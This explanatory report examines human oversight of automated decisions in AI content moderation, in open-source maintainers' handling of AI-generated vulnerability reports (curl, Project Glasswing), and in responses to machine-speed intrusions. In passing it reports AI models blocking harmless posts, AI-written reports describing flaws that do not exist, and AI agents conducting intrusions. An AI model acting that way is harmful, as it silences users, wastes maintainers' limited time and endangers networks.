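A reader who dislikes Lena's joke can report it. Software sorts the reports and may close some without involving a person. A reviewer who receives the report applies the written policy, often knowing little about Lena, and may remove the joke. Lena can then appeal to the platform, and EU law limits how far software alone may decide her complaint. She can also go to an independent dispute body.

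| Stage | Who or what decides | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Software, using scores and thresholds | Write the rules; nobody reads most posts |
| Ranking | Software, using predictions about readers | Choose the goals; nobody places the individual post |
| Report | A reader, then sorting software | The reader judges the post but can't remove it |
| Review | A moderator or a language model | Judge the case, if it reaches a person |
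| Appeal | The platform, then possibly an outside body | Can overrule the earlier decision |

Platforms' moderation rules have become long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words of policy at the smaller social network Bluesky, 10,643 at TikTok and 26,298 at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They argue that applying such detailed rules to every post overloads human moderators and pushes platforms towards automation.

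### Meta's plan to replace reviewers

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on outside moderation companies and more on AI. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms whose staff had reviewed posts for Meta. Social Media Today reported that Meta promised to deploy the new systems once they "consistently perform better" than its current methods. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ quoted Meta as saying that AI "doesn't replace human judgment". EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale* reports that people would still make the larger decisions, such as those about account appeals and reports to the police.

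Language models have quickly taken over half of Meta's human review requests, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which relays reporting by the Financial Times. Meta wants them to handle 90% of requests for some types of content by the end of 2026. The company says its models make 13% fewer errors than people and find 10% more violations. If reviewers got 100 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, the models would get 87 wrong, but Meta's claim doesn't include the reviewers' actual error rate or define an error. Some employees complain that the models block harmless posts and that Meta doesn't measure their performance well enough, which Meta disputes.

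Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' decisions on appeals. If software takes over more of those appeals too, Meta will have fewer new human decisions to use in correcting the software.

### Removals, errors and reversals

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a "statement of reasons" when they remove or restrict a post. The European Commission has published these statements in a database since September 2023, and platforms also publish summary reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the two sources for eight platforms over the second half of 2025, using 630 million statements.

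TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none of theirs that way, although their own reports describe extensive automated moderation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X generally made them on the day the content appeared. Records like these can't provide a reliable estimate of the overall share of decisions that are automated.

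Platforms also report how well their automated systems perform. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break a rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags. The last two columns of the table count actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own terms. The database and the reports should give the same number.

| Platform | Precision | Recall | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
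|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Pinterest | 96% | 93% | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| Snapchat | 94% | 95% | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 98% | 87% | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | 99.8% | 98.65% | none | 20.9 million |
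| YouTube (without advertisements) | 86.35% | 0.15% | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |

Facebook also reports 100% accuracy, which is compatible with missing almost half of all violations. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million break the rules. A system with Facebook's precision and recall would catch 520 of them, miss 480 and wrongly flag about 22 other posts. It would still classify 99.95% of the million posts correctly, because nearly all of them followed the rules.

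YouTube's recall figure is hard to believe. If software took all 30 million actions in its report, a recall of 0.15% would imply about 17 billion violations in half a year. YouTube probably calculated the figure differently from the others, or made a mistake.

Appeals also reveal moderation errors. The European Commission reports in *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures and that platforms reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, outside dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed.

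Neither percentage measures the error rate for all removals, because people choose which decisions to contest. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users contest 50,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 30% of those, or 15,000 posts. The overall error rate could be 1.5%, if every uncontested removal was correct, or 30%, if uncontested removals were wrong as often as contested ones.

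All these counts omit harmful posts that nobody found, because a platform issues no statement of reasons when it does nothing. Majumdar and colleagues looked for such posts on Bluesky by reading 1,000 unflagged posts that closely resembled ones Bluesky had flagged. They judged that 34.6% broke the rules, which is far above the rate for the whole network because they searched where violations were likely. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, they found 27 violations. Bluesky's software and human moderators had caught about one in eight of these.

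### Language models against moderators

In the same study, Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's policy to several language models that can also read images. Gemini 3.5 did best on the random posts, finding 18 of the 27 violations (67% recall) and wrongly flagging about 15 acceptable posts (55% precision). Bluesky's system found far fewer violations but flagged nothing wrongly. Gemini's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's system. A platform that worries more about silencing people than about missing rude posts might still prefer Bluesky's system. The sample contained only 27 violations, so finding or missing a single one changes recall by almost four percentage points.

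The research team's own labels counted as the correct answers. Two members labelled every post and a third settled their disagreements. Bluesky doesn't publish the detailed rules its human moderators follow, so the team gave the models the rules of an outside moderation service that Bluesky uses for some labels.

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with AI models at deciding whether 1,500 videos contained material that certain advertisers avoid, such as drugs, violence or children's content. The reviewers did better, with an F1 score of 0.98 against 0.91 for the best models, but one of those models cost $28 to run, while the reviewers cost $974. All the models wrongly classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as being about drugs, and two made the same mistake with a lawn-care video titled "grass dealer".

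The human score in that comparison comes from a senior colleague who checked a sample of the reviewers' work, so it partly measures agreement within the team. Levi and colleagues work for Zefr, a company that keeps advertisements away from unsuitable content, and they tested models from 2024 and early 2025.

*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judgments of rudeness, and for part of the analysis did not treat any one person's judgment as the truth. The researchers took 520 English posts that Bluesky had labelled rude and 786 random unlabelled ones. Two of the researchers judged each post, and so did seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models agreed with Bluesky on 84% to 91% of posts, while the human judges agreed with one another on 83% to 92%. For rudeness in short English texts, the models agreed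 with the moderators about as often as people agreed with each other.

### When reviewers disagree about what the rule means

Bluesky defines rude posts as crude or disrespectful ones "without constructive purpose". Two careful moderators may disagree about whether mocking a politician's vote has such a purpose. If two equally good moderators agree on 85% of posts and a researcher treats the first one's answers as correct, the second scores 85%. A model that scores 87% on this test agrees with the first moderator more often than the second does, but that doesn't make it a better judge than the second.

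The same texts tend to divide people and machines. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders whose answers the researchers had set aside. In the more reliable of the studies it examined, average agreement was about 0.89 on texts that other coders found clear and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. High average agreement can therefore mean that a test contained many easy texts.

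Moderators often disagree with each other. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities and found that about one case in seven was disputed, meaning at least two moderators took opposite actions. Language models did worse on these cases than on undisputed ones. The researchers counted the last action as correct, although it may only show who had the final word. The communities were mostly political or controversial ones that publish their logs, so disputes may be less common elsewhere.

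Some errors also affect the same people repeatedly. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) lists posts that depend on cultural context among the hard cases, and Lena's joke is such a post. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested moderation models on reclaimed slurs and found that even those with reasonable average accuracy tended to treat such posts as hateful. One of them, WildGuard, was right 37% of the time. A model could score well on a large general test and still remove most of what people like Lena write about themselves.

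Neumann and Turk (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a written policy cannot fully govern the model that receives it. When Majumdar and colleagues added specific rules and exceptions to bare definitions, the models flagged roughly half as many posts and their F1 rose by up to 25%. But two models given the same full policy still disagreed. When one called a post rude, citing the definition of rudeness, the other often called it safe, citing an exception. Whoever writes the policy therefore has to check how a particular model applies it, and check again when the platform changes models.

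### Notes that readers rate

Community Notes, on the social network X, lets volunteers add context to a misleading post instead of having the platform remove it. They propose notes and rate each other's. X shows a note to everyone only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

The scoring software estimates each rating roughly as μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n. Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater is, f_u is the rater's viewpoint, which the software learns from past ratings, and f_n is the note's slant. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after accounting for the other terms. If 60 people from one camp praise a note and the other camp rejects it, the product f_u × f_n accounts for most of the praise and i_n stays low. A note that pleases 20 people in each camp can get a higher i_n even though it has fewer votes.

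Since September 2025, outside developers and X's own team have been able to connect AI systems that write Community Notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) had proposed this arrangement, on the condition that only people rate the notes. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report that their Community Writer, which uses versions of Grok, produced 41% of all notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of those that X showed as helpful. Among posts with a helpful note that month, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones.

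Miller and colleagues run Community Notes, so they are reporting on their own product. Li and Bakker, who built a separate AI writer, got a more mixed result in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). About 13% of their system's notes reached helpful status, compared with 18% of human notes, but the system had a higher success rate than 85% of individual human writers. It tended to submit notes later than people did, so its notes received fewer ratings, and the scoring software penalises notes with few ratings.

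People still decide which notes X shows, but they can only rate what reaches them. The Community Writer software predicts which posts are likely to earn a helpful note and skips the rest. In its largest feed, it keeps only 17% of posts. That feed contains 73% of the posts on which people wrote helpful notes, and 56% remain after the filtering. The software can also delete one of its notes after as few as three ratings, although a note effectively needs ten to count as helpful. Miller and colleagues designed it this way to save raters' scarce time. More than half of the notes still awaiting a verdict have fewer than ten ratings. Human writers can still propose a note on any post the software skipped.

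X has also tried combining human and AI work more closely in its Collaborative Notes, which *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines. An experienced contributor flags a post, and a language model drafts the note. Other contributors rate the draft and suggest changes, and the model revises it.

### Wikipedia's ban on machine-written articles

Wikipedia's editors let bots do routine work but restrict the use of language models to write articles. They have used bots since 2002, and some bots undo obvious vandalism without human approval. In August 2025 the English-language edition let editors nominate articles for speedy deletion, which skips the usual debate, if they suspected a language model had written them. In March 2026 it prohibited using language models to generate or rewrite article text. Editors may still use them to copyedit their own writing and to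 translate articles from other editions.

Wikipedia's rule depends on editors noticing machine-written text that nobody has checked. A reference to a book that doesn't exist is good evidence of this, but a well-edited machine draft may look like anyone else's prose. Volunteers with administrator rights do the deleting, and anyone who objects can ask that administrator to reconsider or take the case to a public review. Relying on people to spot, delete and review these texts takes a great deal of unpaid work. An editor may need an hour to check the sources of a plausible article that an AI system can produce in a minute.

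### Machines first, people on appeal

A platform the size of Facebook can't copy Wikipedia's arrangement for every post. The usual proposal is for machines to judge first and people to hear appeals. Machines can answer within seconds and spare reviewers from watching violent videos all day. People could then focus on the cases that need their attention, and the studies of rudeness and of ambiguous texts suggest that models do best where that attention is least needed. The Reddit logs also show that people do reverse automated removals. In 93% of the disputes that began with a bot and ended with a person, a person restored what the bot had removed. However, those bots were mostly simple, and the data end in November 2022.

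Appeal reviewers see only the decisions that someone contests. Lena might delete the slur and post the joke again instead of appealing. If most people in her position do that, the platform will record few successful appeals over reclaimed slurs and may conclude that its model handles them well. A model trained on appeal decisions also won't learn from mistakes that nobody contested. Someone who receives abuse can report it, but a person whose photograph circulates in a private group may not know to report it. Authors can hardly contest a loss of readers that they never notice.

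Even people who appeal may not get a real review. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent dispute bodies, reports in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of its cases about suspended accounts, platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content it needed to review the decision. Its staff had the authority to disagree with the platform but lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

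Platforms could send some posts to human reviewers before anyone complains. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) tests a way to choose these posts, using disagreement among several AI agents to predict which ones reviewers would disagree about. This would help with posts that divide the agents, but it wouldn't help Lena if they all made the same mistake about her joke.

Random checks would find some of those shared mistakes. A platform could have people review a random sample of all posts, including those its software left up, without showing them what the software decided. If 2.7% of posts broke the rules, as in the Bluesky sample, checking 10,000 would turn up about 270 violations and estimate the overall rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. But a language used in one post in a thousand would account for only about ten posts in that sample. To learn how its software treats speakers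 of that language, the platform would need a separate sample of their posts and reviewers who can read the language.

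## Can people keep deciding which code enters shared software?

Anyone can read an open-source project's code, reuse it and propose changes. In many projects, a maintainer still reads each proposed change before deciding whether to accept it. Maintainers also receive reports of security flaws in code they have already accepted, and these reports have become much harder to keep up with.

The curl project makes a tool and a library for transferring data over the Internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. In July 2026 the project refused all vulnerability reports for a month so that its maintainers could rest, as Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026).

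### How a change gets in

A contributor edits a copy of the code and sends the changes to the project, usually as a pull request. Automated tests run on the changes. Maintainers read them, ask for corrections, and then merge them into the shared code or reject them. Users receive merged changes with the next release.

Nearly 1,500 people have had code merged into curl, but few of them decide what goes in. Stenberg counted seven people on the security team when it was receiving three or four reports a week. No company or foundation owns curl, and support contracts pay for some of the work. Some other projects have a single unpaid maintainer.

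Much software depends on a few people because developers reuse code. A developer whose program needs to fetch a file includes libcurl instead of writing 176,000 lines of networking code, and thousands of others do the same. Projects can't add reviewers quickly because judging a change requires knowing how the rest of the code works, which takes years to learn.

Automated tests are a poor substitute for this knowledge. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects, and would have rejected many of them. In a small check for the opposite mistake, maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid change for only one of 27 problems. On this evidence, maintainers have a decent reason to refuse a change that fails the tests but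 only a weak reason to accept one because it passes. Newer coding systems may write changes that maintainers like better.

curl's maintainers use AI reviewers as well as tests. Stenberg says that once people can find nothing more to correct in a complicated change, the software often finds another problem or two worth fixing. He still thinks human reviewers are much better at keeping a change in line with the project's design. He also wants to know how curl works, because that helps him make later decisions. A maintainer who stopped reading changes would save time now but gradually lose the epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer.

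For new code, maintainers are in the loop in Baum and Laux's sense, since a change that nobody reads stays out. An overloaded project therefore improves more slowly, but it doesn't admit bad code just because its maintainers are busy. When someone reports a vulnerability, however, the flawed code is already on users' machines, and it stays there until somebody acts on the report.

### From a flaw to a repaired machine

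Before a user is safe from a flaw, people must find it, reproduce it with an input that triggers it, judge whether an attacker could use it, write a patch, release a corrected version, and install that version on the machines that need it. AI systems have made finding and reproducing flaws much easier and have helped unevenly with the other steps.

Valsorda (2026) argues that maintainers used to owe people who reported security flaws a quick answer, because those reporters brought rare insight and kept it secret until a fix was ready. He argues that this has changed because language models are now as good as almost any security researcher, and maintainers and attackers can run them too. Reporters don't even need to understand what they send. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes how OpenClaw, an open-source agent, lets almost anyone search projects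 for flaws and submit reports automatically. Many of the people behind such reports can't answer the maintainers' follow-up questions.

Reproducing a flaw used to be a complicated part of reporting it, but now takes "just a prompt or two", according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from the autumn of 2026.

Judging is harder to automate, partly because it depends on what a project promises its users. curl publishes a list of problems that it doesn't count as vulnerabilities, including small memory leaks and failures that occur only when another program misuses the library. The security team rates the severity of the rest as low, medium, high or critical. The project also assigns its own entries in the CVE system, a worldwide catalogue of known vulnerabilities. As Stenberg notes in *a CVE dispute* (2026), the team has to grade flaws without knowing how people use curl. The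 maintainers both write the rules and apply them to each case.

Models often rate flaws as more serious than people do. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports on 1,752 flaws that the company's model rated high or critical in severity. Human reviewers confirmed that 90.6% of them were real, but that only 62.4% were high or critical.

Reports of flaws sometimes include a patch, but maintainers still have to check it. Releasing a fix takes care because attackers can use it to find the flaw. For a severe flaw, curl's developers work in private and warn the makers of operating systems no more than seven days before the release. They add the fix to the public code within 48 hours of the release. Stenberg explained in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that they brought a release forward to 14 October 2026 because of one severe flaw, and fixed 21 lesser ones in the same release.

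Even then, old copies remain in use. A large American power company asked Stenberg to update a vulnerable copy of libcurl on its Windows machines. He couldn't, because another application had installed it, and only whoever built that copy could replace it without risking a crash. curl's maintainers knew what was wrong and wanted to fix it, but had no way to update that copy themselves.

### What Project Glasswing found and what maintainers fixed

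Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, started Project Glasswing in April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had held back from general release, so they could find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls each distinct crash or suspected vulnerability from the scans a candidate before anyone has checked it. Six outside security firms try to reproduce candidates, grade the real ones and write reports for maintainers. Anthropic sends other findings to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers have asked for everything.

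Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals. For May, the table combines Anthropic's first progress report with the dashboard figures that Coopersmith quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
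| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460, even though the share with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%. Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the rest, even if no new reports came in.

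Anthropic had already reported in May that several maintainers said they were badly short of time, and that some had asked it to slow down so they could design patches. A high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic gave two other reasons for the low count. Maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before details become public, and some fix flaws without announcing it. By November, that period would have ended for flaws reported by May, so the first reason explains less of the low count.

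Companies seem to fix their own code faster than volunteers fix open-source code. Anthropic says that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, and that business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 in three weeks. Anthropic says those customers were faster because they were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually wait for volunteers. But VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, hears from companies' security response teams as well as open-source projects that reports are overwhelming them.

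In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026), a well-known security writer, found the May figures suspicious because so few of the flaws had patches. He objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked to be trusted. He also rejected the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, but his post gives no measurements to support his view.

A public ledger partly addresses his objection. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details that doesn't reveal them. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that they haven't been altered. This prevents the company from inventing findings afterwards, but outsiders can't assess a finding until its details are released. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the ledger went about three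 months without an update after its publication in May.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, counted the entries again in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. The ledger listed 217 of the remaining 5,276, or 4%, as fixed. Anthropic's own total of 629 patches is almost three times as high. The gap may come from timing, since the ledger shows an entry's details only when its disclosure period closes, but the two counts alone can't confirm that.

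Garrity also questions Anthropic's figure for accuracy. The outside firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 candidates they reviewed, or 94.2%. The confirmed total includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code is hard to reach. The 94.2% therefore measures how often a firm thought the flaw was real, and maintainers can't tell from it how many of the reports are worth their time.

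### A year of reports at curl

At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports because its maintainers were tired of AI-written reports describing flaws that didn't exist. Rewards encourage people to send guesses when they lose nothing by being wrong. The project also moved its reports to a different website, then moved them back on 1 March. Stenberg calls the first move a mistake in *curl security moves again* (2026).

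Reports of invented flaws had almost stopped by spring, but the workload grew. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. Most were long, detailed and accurate. Reports kept increasing without the rewards, so the rewards can't have been the main reason people sent them.

Linux kernel developers saw the same change. In *Significant raise of reports*, wtarreau (2026), a participant in the kernel's security list, recalls that it received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. By March 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct, and the team had brought in more maintainers to handle them.

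Stenberg wrote in May that he spent almost all his days on security reports and that his wife had, for the first time, raised concerns about his working hours. During the July break, he ignored the one report that reached his private email. Maintainers went back to reviewing features and improving the documentation, and they knew of no emergencies. In August, Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while, but said it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited.

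The relief was temporary, and on 26 October the project began asking people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help to judge and fix them. Attackers can read these reports too, and Stenberg accepts that some users will be at risk for longer. Only reports of high- and critical-severity flaws stay private, and over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below that level.

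Anthropic's new scanning service sent curl 45 vulnerability reports on 5 November, after a maintainer signed the project up. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs, and one as completely wrong. The patch suggested in that last report would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

These results conflict with Anthropic's high accuracy figures less than they seem to. Forty-one of the 45 reports (91%) described something that needed fixing, but only 11% described a vulnerability by curl's standards. The model was good at finding mistakes in the code but poor at telling which ones mattered for security. Curl has also gradually raised its bar for a low-severity vulnerability, partly because of the pressure of reports. Maintainers with too little time to judge cases can still change the rules so that fewer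 bugs have to be handled as vulnerabilities, but users then depend on those rules being sensible.

### How a backlog grows

A few more security reports can overwhelm a project that was coping. Suppose a project receives eight reports a week, roughly curl's rate in May, and each takes three hours to read, reproduce and judge. Half describe something that needs fixing, and each fix takes six more hours. An ImageMagick maintainer took 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand one report, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news article.

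The average report then takes 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 6 hours. If the maintainers together have 30 hours a week, they can finish five reports a week. The backlog grows by three a week and reaches 78 after 26 weeks. If only four reports arrived each week, the same people would have six hours to spare.

If maintainers handle reports in order, one that arrives at the end of the six months waits 78 ÷ 5 = 15.6 weeks, or 109 days. Under the usual 90-day disclosure convention, its details could be public before a maintainer opens it.

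In this example, the maintainers can still judge every report. Reading all eight takes 24 hours, which leaves six hours, enough to fix one of the week's four real problems. They would remain gatekeepers, but they would not have time to repair most of the flaws they confirmed.

The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Change to the example | Hours of work arriving each week | Hours available each week | Hours of unfinished work after 26 weeks |
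|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 30 | 468 |
| Someone removes two duplicates a week | 42 | 30 | 312 |
| A perfect filter removes the four reports that need no fix | 36 | 30 | 156 |
| Attached patches halve the time for each fix | 36 | 30 | 156 |
| Perfect filter and attached patches | 24 | 30 | 0 |
| Sponsors pay for 20 more hours a week | 48 | 50 | 0 |

Even a perfect filter would leave a growing backlog in this example, because the real flaws alone take more time than the maintainers have. The numbers are invented, so the remedies could rank differently in another project. For example, a project that receives mostly junk would gain far more from filtering.

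The example also assumes that the rate at which reports arrive doesn't depend on what the maintainers do. Whenever curl announces a set of vulnerabilities and fixes, people with AI tools search for similar mistakes in nearby code. Fixing flaws faster could therefore bring in more reports, at least until fewer flaws remain.

### Slower reports, attached patches and paid hours

Anthropic could limit its reports to the number maintainers can handle. In the example, a sender that limited itself to five a week would avoid overloading the project, but after six months it would still have the other 78 reports to send. A similar backlog has already formed. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings by November, but only 1,862 reports had reached maintainers by that route. The company says it and its partners haven't had the capacity to report them all.

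Sending bug reports gradually eases the load on maintainers and lets a sender put the worst flaws first, but other people can still find the same flaws while they wait to be reported. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, warned that if one person found a bug with AI tools, somebody else probably found it too. The kernel's security list now receives duplicate reports daily.

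A pause has similar limits. If the maintainers in the example rested for four of the 26 weeks and all the postponed reports arrived later, they would end with a backlog of 98 reports instead of 78. The pause may still be worthwhile, because the calculation treats the 30 hours as fixed, and exhausted maintainers may leave for good.

Torvalds also asks people who use AI tools to write a patch, not just send a report. At curl, some of the patches that came with Anthropic's 45 reports were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. Somebody must also review an attached patch as carefully as any other change to shared code. A maintainer who merged the backwards report's patch on trust would have made curl less safe. The table assumes that the time for each fix halves, which may be too optimistic for now.

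More paid hours would help most directly, because maintainers could use them at every step of their work. Stenberg has asked companies that use curl to buy support contracts so that the project can pay more developers. In July paying customers kept full service while everyone else had to wait, yet no new customers signed up. Every company that relies on curl benefits from a fix whether or not it paid, so each can wait for others to pay. New developers also need time to learn to judge code well, and existing maintainers have to train them. Sponsors may also want their own problems fixed first, which can lead maintainers to put those ahead of work that would protect the most users.

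A public clearing house could collect reports from many senders, combine the duplicates and send maintainers one report per flaw. Duplicates made up 23% of Anthropic's ledger, which covers only one company's programme, so combining reports from all senders might spare maintainers a large number of them. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process and sort reports. But a clearing house would hold details of thousands of unpatched flaws, which would make it a tempting target for thieves and spies. Maintainers would also have to trust its operators not to exploit those flaws themselves.

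An outside body can already overrule maintainers on what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg explains that if curl refuses to give a real vulnerability a CVE number, the reporter can appeal and someone else can assign one, so the project can't dismiss every low-severity report. A clearing house with its own rules on severity could make more of these decisions, even if it began as a service for removing duplicate reports.

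### Who does the judging when someone else filters

GitHub, where many projects keep their code, and its owner Microsoft tested the most thorough filter in 2026. Their pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, 2026).

A Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security staff removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers checked the findings by hand and worked out fixes. 商傳媒 reports that the manual checks averaged about two days per project. By 15 November maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of those fixes.

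Anthropic counts a flaw as patched only once the project has released the fix. By that measure the pilot's figure is 14% rather than 56%, barely above the 12% for Anthropic's reports. Even this comparison is limited, because the two programmes chose different projects and ran for different periods. The maintainers' comments on the pilot are better evidence. The ImageMagick maintainer found that checked reports with suggested fixes made the work much more efficient. A Netty maintainer said that fixing flaws, not finding them, was now the hard part and depended entirely on maintainers' limited time.

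Someone has to spend time on each weak finding, and a filter mostly changes who does. Grant Bourzikas of Cloudflare, quoted by CyberScoop, says a model's tendency to speculate is reasonable in a tool for exploring code but "ruinous" for a triage queue, because dismissing each speculative finding takes attention. Microsoft can pay seven researchers to do that work, but a volunteer with two free hours in the evening can't.

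The maintainers in the pilot could reject any of the 99 reports, write a different patch, or leave the code unchanged, but Microsoft and GitHub had decided which findings they would see. If a filter passed on 99 of 5,000 findings, and just 2% of the 4,901 it discarded were real, it would hide about 98 flaws, almost as many as the findings it passed on. The maintainers wouldn't notice, just as email users never learn about messages the server refused.

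Filtering can also fail when the people doing it don't know the project well. An outside researcher may discard a crash as harmless without knowing that hospitals run the program in a way that makes it dangerous. Or the researcher may pass on dozens of findings that the project's policy excludes. Maintainers don't know every use of their software either, but they usually know more about its design and what it is supposed to guarantee than a company that spent two days on it.

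Anthropic's scanning service sends its findings in bulk to maintainers who enrol. They decide which ones matter, but they also do nearly all the work. After handling 45 reports of mostly trivial flaws, Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, wrote that the project might reconsider taking part.

Projects could keep more control without reading every finding. A project could write the filter's rules, starting from a policy like curl's list of excluded problems, and require a reason for each discarded finding. Its maintainers could also check a random sample of the discards. If 2% of the discards were real flaws, a sample of 200 would contain about four, enough to show that the filter was missing some. At three hours per finding, checking the sample would take 600 hours, more than the whole backlog in the example. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 33 hours but would probably miss the subtler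 flaws.

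## Can people stop attacks that run at machine speed?

A maintainer who is unsure about a change can keep it out of the project for a week while deciding. People who defend a network can't wait, because an intruder who is already inside keeps going while they think. This problem has become more pressing now that AI agents can carry out a whole intrusion without a person directing each step.

### From alert to containment

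A security team responds to an attack in four stages: detection, triage, decision and containment. Software does nearly all the detection. It monitors logins, network traffic and running programs, and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Large organisations can get thousands of alerts a day, most of them harmless, so analysts and their tools triage them by discarding false alarms and ranking the rest by urgency. Someone then decides whether to act. To contain an intrusion, the team might disconnect a machine from the network, cancel a stolen password or block an outside address. Repairing the flaw that let the intruder in comes later and can take weeks.

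Suppose a program that normally reads invoices starts listing every employee's account at two in the morning. An intruder could be responsible, or an administrator could have changed the program the previous afternoon. An analyst might look up who last changed it, check whether it has contacted an unfamiliar address, and try to reach the administrator. These checks take minutes, and the attack may not take much longer.

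### A 22-minute attack

In a hypothetical attack, the intruder's software needs 12 minutes to get from the first machine to the customer records and another 10 to copy them. The company's software needs two minutes to detect something odd and one minute to rank the alert. Disconnecting the first machine takes one more minute and stops the attack. The only other delay is the time a person takes to respond to the alert.

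| Arrangement | Minutes to reach a person | Minutes the person spends on the evidence | Machine disconnected at minute | Records copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer on call, asleep at home | 15 | 10 | 29 | All |
| An analyst at a desk all night | 1 | 5 | 10 | None |
| The same analyst, with two alerts ahead in the queue | 11 | 5 | 20 | 80% |
| Software disconnects the machine and a person checks afterwards | 0 | 0 | 4 | None |

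The engineer has a working button and intends to use it, but presses it six minutes after the last record is gone. The analyst at the desk succeeds only on quiet nights, and an attacker could make any night busy by first setting off a few harmless alerts.

In the last row, the company has authorised the software in advance to disconnect certain machines under certain conditions. In Baum and Laux's terms, this moves the person from in the loop to on the loop. The engineer still wakes up, reads the evidence and finishes at minute 28. If the alert was false, the engineer reconnects the machine, which has been offline for about 24 minutes. This works because disconnecting a machine is easy to undo. Software that wiped the machine would stop the attack just as fast, but would also destroy the evidence and the owner's work.

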